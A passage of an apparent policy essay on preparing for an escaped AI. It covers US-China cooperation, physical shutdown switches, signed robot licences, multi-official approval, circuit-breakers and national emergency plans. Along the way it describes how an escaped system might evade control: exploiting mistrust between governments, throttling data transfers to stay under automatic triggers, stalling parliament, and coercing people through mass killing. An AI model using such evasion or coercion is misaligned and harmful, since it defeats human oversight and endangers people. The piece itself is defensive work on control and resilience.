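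The leaders expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that the two governments need a habit of talking before a crisis comes. The channel could help build that habit. But a phone line mostly lets negotiations start sooner, and in this case the two sides would still have to negotiate almost everything.

### Would a common enemy unite them?

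Yudkowsky and Soares think that governments which understood the danger would cooperate out of fear for their own lives. They note that even North Korea has never used its nuclear weapons, because its leaders know that nobody would win a nuclear war. Enemies have formed alliances before. The Soviet Union fought alongside Britain and the United States from 1941, and China and the United States were allies in the same war, as Xinhua noted in its list of summit outcomes.

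China's experience in that war is less encouraging. The Nationalists and the Communists suspended their civil war in 1937 to fight Japan. In January 1941 Nationalist troops attacked a nominally allied Communist army, and the civil war resumed after Japan's defeat. Both parties agreed that Japan was the enemy, but they kept preparing to fight each other.

If an escaped AI attacked American networks from Chinese computers, Washington might conclude that Beijing controlled it. Players in RAND's exercise found that the right response to China ruled out the right response to a rogue AI. Each side would also wonder whether the other was keeping a captured copy to study. If both agreed to shut down their data centres, the first to do so would be exposed until the other followed.

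Recent events give officials plenty of reason to be suspicious. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected this to strain relations. Bessent also said that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. An official who already considers Chinese AI dangerous will not easily believe that a hostile AI on Chinese servers has nothing to do with the Chinese government.

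The two arguments apply at different times. A common enemy could unite the two governments once both were convinced that nobody controlled the system. Until then, their suspicion of each other would probably be stronger, and the system would have a strong reason to prolong it. If the system could convince each government that the other was already helping it, it would not need help from either.

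## How much does preparation before an escape change?

Someone who thinks institutions are too slow to respond to an escape can still want them to prepare for one. On this view, a treaty that governments begin after the escape will come too late, but one they finish beforehand can make a fast response possible. RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* says that RAND researchers have repeatedly found that people have to develop the tools and plans for a crisis long before it arrives. Smith and colleagues report that players in the Robot Insurgency exercise similarly wanted the ability to analyse AI and cyberattacks quickly, tougher critical infrastructure and a detailed response plan in place before a crisis.

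Preparation can help meet the timing condition by shortening the time people take to notice, agree and act. In the earlier case, governments that had already agreed could finish in eight days. Preparation can also lengthen the contestable period by making it harder for the system to become unstoppable. An eight-day response fails if the system needs only five days to become unstoppable, but succeeds if tougher infrastructure forces it to take ten.

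The compromise also depends on people finishing the preparations in time. Half a food reserve still feeds people for half as long, but if a shutdown agreement leaves out one of the main powers, the system may be able to keep running in that country.

### Keeping control recoverable

Gruetzemacher calls this kind of preparation resilience. One half is meant to turn incidents in which people could never regain control into ones in which regaining it is extremely costly. He proposes that experts list every condition people would need to regain control, then look for ways to guarantee each one. The guarantees should be based on the laws of physics or mathematics, because a superintelligence could outplan people but could not break those laws.

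If an AI took over every computer that runs the power grid, and switches at power stations responded only to software, people might have no way to cut off the AI's electricity. Gruetzemacher therefore wants every large power station and distribution system to have a shutdown control that people operate physically and that no cyberattack can bypass. Restarting the power would require two people to prove their identities in person. The AI could not move a switch that has no motor and no connection to a computer without the help of a person or a robot.

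Data centres would need similar switches for their own generators. Otherwise those with the most fuel could keep running for about four days after the grid went down.

In his second example, each robot would need regular permission from a centre that people control, and its hardware would stop it from working when the permission ran out. The centre would sign each permission with a secret key. The robot could check the signature with a matching public key, but nobody could use the public key to forge a signature. This works much like the chip licences described earlier, with the advantage that most of the world's robots have not been built yet.

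In the earlier example, factories make 10,000 humanoids this year and double their output every year. If every robot built from the fourth year on needed a signature, only 70,000 of the 1.27 million built by the end of the seventh year would work without one. If the rule began in the seventh year, 630,000 would work without one. A system with its own factory could leave the check out, but it would first have to build that factory with signed robots or human workers.

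Gruetzemacher also wants governments to monitor equipment for engineering organisms, because many takeover scenarios involve an artificial disease. This monitoring would also hinder terrorists.

These are examples of what a guarantee might look like, not tested designs. He is unsure which organisation could take on the whole list, and many of the measures would achieve little if only a few countries adopted them. For example, an AI that could not restart the grid in France could still use the grid in a country that had never installed the switches.

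### Making a shutdown survivable

Resilience also reduces the harm people do to themselves when they shut things down. Leaders who expect millions of deaths from a power cut will hesitate to order one. If they know people have food, water and medicine, they can decide sooner.

The earlier rule for weighing false alarms gives a rough idea of how much sooner leaders could act. In that example, a $1 trillion national shutdown was worthwhile if the chance of a real threat was above 10 percent. If reserves and backup systems cut the cost to $200 billion, the threshold would fall to 2 percent. If evidence built up as quickly as in that example, leaders who followed this rule could act about a week sooner.

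Reserves may help even more by letting people keep a shutdown going. In the earlier example with 50 hidden copies, investigators needed three searches to be almost sure of finding them all. If each search took three weeks, a country that ran out of food after a month would have to restore services while some copies were probably still hidden. A country that could last nine weeks could finish all three.

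Gruetzemacher thinks food is probably the easiest place to start, because researchers have already studied how to feed people after global catastrophes, though he writes that no state has acted on their work. He also worries about supplies of medicine, and about natural gas in cold countries in winter. Stored food is of limited use without fuel for lorries or electricity for water pumps, so a country would have to plan for these together.

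He also expects resilience to deter some AI systems, because a takeover is harder to plan against people who can withstand a shutdown. It may not deter a system that expects its developer to replace it soon.

### Would the safeguards hold?

Gruetzemacher assumes that systems secure today could also withstand a superintelligence. He takes this from *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, in which two RAND researchers, Vermeer and Heitzenrater, present it as a hypothesis. They treat a superintelligence as an extremely capable attacker that still faces limits on what anyone can compute, learn from a message or do to physical objects. Engineers would build layers of defences on those limits until the only attacks left were likely to fail or be noticed.

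In one example, Alice sends Bob a secret message and an AI called AIvan tries to read it. If AIvan can find encryption keys stored on a computer, Alice and Bob move the keys offline. They then add shielding that blocks stray radio signals, and codes meant to resist quantum computers. Those codes rely on mathematical problems that people believe are hard, but a superintelligence might find an easy solution. So if AIvan is capable enough, Alice and Bob use a one-time pad, which doesn't rely on such problems.

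To see how a one-time pad works, suppose Alice has to answer yes or no, and she and Bob secretly tossed a coin beforehand. If it came up heads, she sends the opposite of what she means. If AIvan intercepts a "yes", it cannot work out her answer, because it does not know how the coin landed. A longer message needs a separate toss for every binary digit, and Alice and Bob can never reuse one. No amount of intelligence can extract information that the intercepted message does not contain. But Alice and Bob have to share the coin tosses before they need them, so only people who prepared can use this defence.

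AIvan could still try to persuade Bob to reveal the message. Vermeer and Heitzenrater reply that persuasion can fail and that a failed attempt may give the AI away. Failure and detection are both more likely when several people must approve an action. Suppose restarting a power grid requires all five parts of a key, each held by a different official, and the AI has an independent 20 percent chance of persuading each of them. Its chance of persuading all five is about 0.03 percent. In nearly every attempt, at least one official would refuse and could raise the alarm.

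Requiring all five officials to order a grid shutdown would be dangerous. If each official were independently reachable 90 percent of the time, all five would be reachable only 59 percent of the time, while at least three would be reachable 99 percent of the time. Governments could therefore let any three officials order a shutdown but require all five for a restart.

A critic of the RAND paper agrees that chains of people are promising but disputes the premise that safeguards like today's can keep out a far more intelligent attacker. People have already defeated many such safeguards. Stuxnet, a program that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, got into a plant that had no internet connection, and a guard fooled by the AI can open a shielded room. The critic also thinks repeatedly testing and improving the defences could take years, which people would not have if AI advanced quickly.

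Vermeer and Heitzenrater want to give defenders time to react by making attacks slower, more resource-intensive and easier to notice, though they do not promise perfect defence. Obstacles gain that time only if somebody is watching them. Stuxnet shows that even this more modest aim can fail, because security researchers discovered it in 2010, after it had already done damage.

The critic's other worry is how much people would have to protect. An AI could kill 1 percent of humanity to frighten the rest into obeying, perhaps with nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, poisoned water or hacked cars. This seems to be the more serious difficulty, because engineers may well be able to protect a few hundred power switches, but the list of things that could kill 80 million people is long and probably incomplete. The critic still favours trying, since tougher infrastructure protects people no matter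 who built the AI or whether its makers lost control of it or misused it.

### Orders given in advance

Hardening gives people more time to respond, and orders given in advance let them respond faster. American stock exchanges stop trading for 15 minutes if the main share index falls 7 percent in a day, and nuclear reactors shut down automatically when their readings leave the safe range, so nobody has to persuade an official first. Gruetzemacher thinks governments could set up similar "circuit-breakers" for AI now without losing much political support.

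Gruetzemacher recommends circuit-breakers mainly for accidents, such as many AI agents using up energy or money faster than people can intervene. Separating the agents stops that kind of problem, but an escaped superintelligence would adapt. If it learned that a data centre disconnected itself when outgoing traffic doubled, it could send its files more slowly to avoid triggering the disconnection. Against an adversary, he prefers the escalating measures described earlier, which people order deliberately.

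Automatic triggers also cause false alarms. A trigger that monitors 1,000 data centres, with a 0.1 percent chance per year of going off by mistake at each, would cause about one false alarm a year. At the earlier figures, that false alarm would cost $100 million if the trigger isolated only the affected data centre, and $1 trillion if it started a national shutdown. Governments could reasonably automate the isolation of a single data centre, but would want people to decide on a national shutdown.

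Governments can settle most of the decision to disconnect machines before an escape. A standing order could specify which officials may act, what evidence they need, which machines they may disconnect and how long the order lasts. During the crisis, the officials would only have to judge whether the evidence met the standard.

### What have governments planned?

China has gone furthest in written planning, but its national emergency plan of February 2025, published in Xinhua's *中共中央 国务院印发《国家突发事件总体应急预案》*, mentions AI security only once, in a long list of things that officials should monitor, along with earthquakes, infectious diseases and unusual financial activity. The Strategist's *China has an AI crisis plan. Australia should, too* (2026) is therefore generous in calling China the only country with a national plan for an AI crisis.

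The plan still grants considerable general powers. The Communist Party leadership and the State Council, China's cabinet, direct the response to the most serious emergencies and can create a national command that includes the military. Authorities can halt production and transport and requisition property. Local officials must immediately report anything that could become a major emergency, even if it does not yet meet the usual threshold, and officials must quickly raise the response level for unlikely but extreme events. In principle, though, the province where a major emergency happens leads the response at first, and an escaped AI could be in ten provinces on the first day.

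China's cybersecurity standards committee issued guidance on incidents at generative AI services in September 2025. It sets out four levels of severity and four phases of response, from prevention to recovery. Severity depends on factors such as the importance of the affected service and the size of the business losses, according to MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025). An AI that quietly copied itself and broke nothing might therefore get a low rating. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, find that Chinese rules mostly address harmful content and ordinary security, and preparation for AI catastrophes remains underdeveloped.

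Chinese regulators can act quickly when they recognise a problem. In early 2026, they restricted the use of OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, at state-owned companies and government agencies soon after it had spread through companies and local governments. But those organisations knew they were using it and had good reason to obey.

China also has the shortest of several reporting deadlines. According to the lawyers 李, 黄 and 赵 (2026) in *数据安全事件频发，企业如何防御？（下）*, companies there have four hours to make a first report of a serious cybersecurity incident, and sometimes only one hour in finance. Zhang and colleagues list longer limits for AI incidents elsewhere: two days under the European Union's voluntary code if critical infrastructure suffers serious and irreversible disruption, 72 hours in New York, and 24 hours in California if people are in imminent danger. These deadlines help only once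 a company realises it has an incident to report.

Australia decided in December 2025 to handle AI incidents within its existing crisis system. The Strategist warns that officials might then treat an AI crisis as a cyber incident, which Australia defines as a threat to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of data or systems. An AI that copies itself while resisting shutdown may not fit that definition, so the government could bring in the wrong people and give them unsuitable instructions.

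In October 2026, Britain's minister for AI, Narayan, told Parliament that the government would create a specialist capability for major incidents involving AI agents and consider how a cybersecurity bill could better protect essential services (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). He said Britain could not rely solely on AI companies to assess the risks.

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a RAND report, found no clear threshold at which a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. It recommends that AI developers write rules for escalating an alarm and practise them regularly. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) calls for emergency plans that are easy to carry out, but mostly covers earlier steps, such as limiting which tools an AI can use and what it may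 do without permission.

| Plan or proposal | Who may order what | How quickly | Rehearsal |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's national plan | Party and state leaders can halt production and transport | Immediate reporting of possible major emergencies | Compulsory regular drills, none specifically for AI |
| China's AI guidance | Advice to AI companies, with no binding force | Real-time monitoring | Up to the companies |
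| Britain's 2026 measures | A specialist team; possible changes to a bill | Depends on how the government sets up the team | Too new to have a record |
| Somani and colleagues | Developers escalate; governments consider compulsory reporting | Rapid containment, but no agreed trigger | Recommends regular exercises |
| Apollo Research | Developers and users limit an AI's tools and permissions | Before deployment, with emergency plans as a backup | Recommends testing before deployment |

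In RAND's exercise, advisers practised deciding what to recommend, but nobody had to get a power company to disconnect a data centre. A drill with real switches could show whether people would take two days or 40 to act, instead of the 14 in the invented case. It would also reveal problems such as a locked room or an outdated telephone number before an emergency.

### Could preparation backfire?

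Most emergency plans assume human opponents, who need sleep and make mistakes. Gruetzemacher considers that assumption unacceptable in any law meant to protect against AI. Governments could let the best available AI attack their plans during exercises, as OpenAI did with its own training environment. A superintelligence might still find attacks that today's AI missed. Hand-operated switches depend less on guessing how clever the opponent is, which is a good reason to build the most important defences around devices like them.

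The system may also have read the plan. Designers of codes have long assumed that the enemy knows everything about their method except the key, and governments could assume the same about their plans. Knowing about a hand-operated power switch would not help an AI turn the power back on, but knowing which 20 data centres officials will close first would help it, so officials should keep that list secret and change it often. A published timetable would give a hidden system a reason to act before people finished preparing, when both it and they would be weaker than they would be later.

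Governments might abuse the power to shut down communications and data centres. During mass protests in January 2011, Egypt's government cut off nearly all of the country's internet access for about five days. Requiring several officials to agree to a shutdown would help, as would a time limit. But if a shutdown expires after three days unless parliament renews it, the AI only has to stall parliament to end it. A would-be dictator could use the same tactic to prolong a shutdown that continues until parliament ends it. One answer is to set short limits for communications, which dictators most want to control, and longer ones for large data centres.

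People who feel ready for an escape may also try less hard to prevent one. Gruetzemacher recommends resilience partly because it is politically easier than slowing AI development. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also proposes making the United States more resilient without restricting the pace of AI progress, though it focuses mainly on rival states. Politicians could easily treat resilience as a substitute for restrictions.

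Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of an escape and a 90 percent chance that an escape ends in catastrophe, for an overall risk of 9 percent. If preparation reduces the chance that an escape ends in catastrophe to 60 percent, the overall risk falls to 6 percent. Preparation might also make developers more confident, and so make an escape more likely, but in this example the chance of an escape would have to rise by half, to 15 percent, to cancel the benefit. Nobody knows how strongly preparation would affect developers' behaviour.

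Much of the preparation would not give developers an excuse to take more risks. Food reserves, for example, are also useful in a war or a volcanic winter, and few companies would train a more dangerous AI because a government had stored more food. A well-publicised "off switch" is more likely to encourage risk-taking. Apollo Research deals with this problem by putting avoidance first. It wants people to delay or avoid giving any advanced AI so much ability and access that a single failure could lead to loss of control, and to keep emergency plans in case someone does so anyway.
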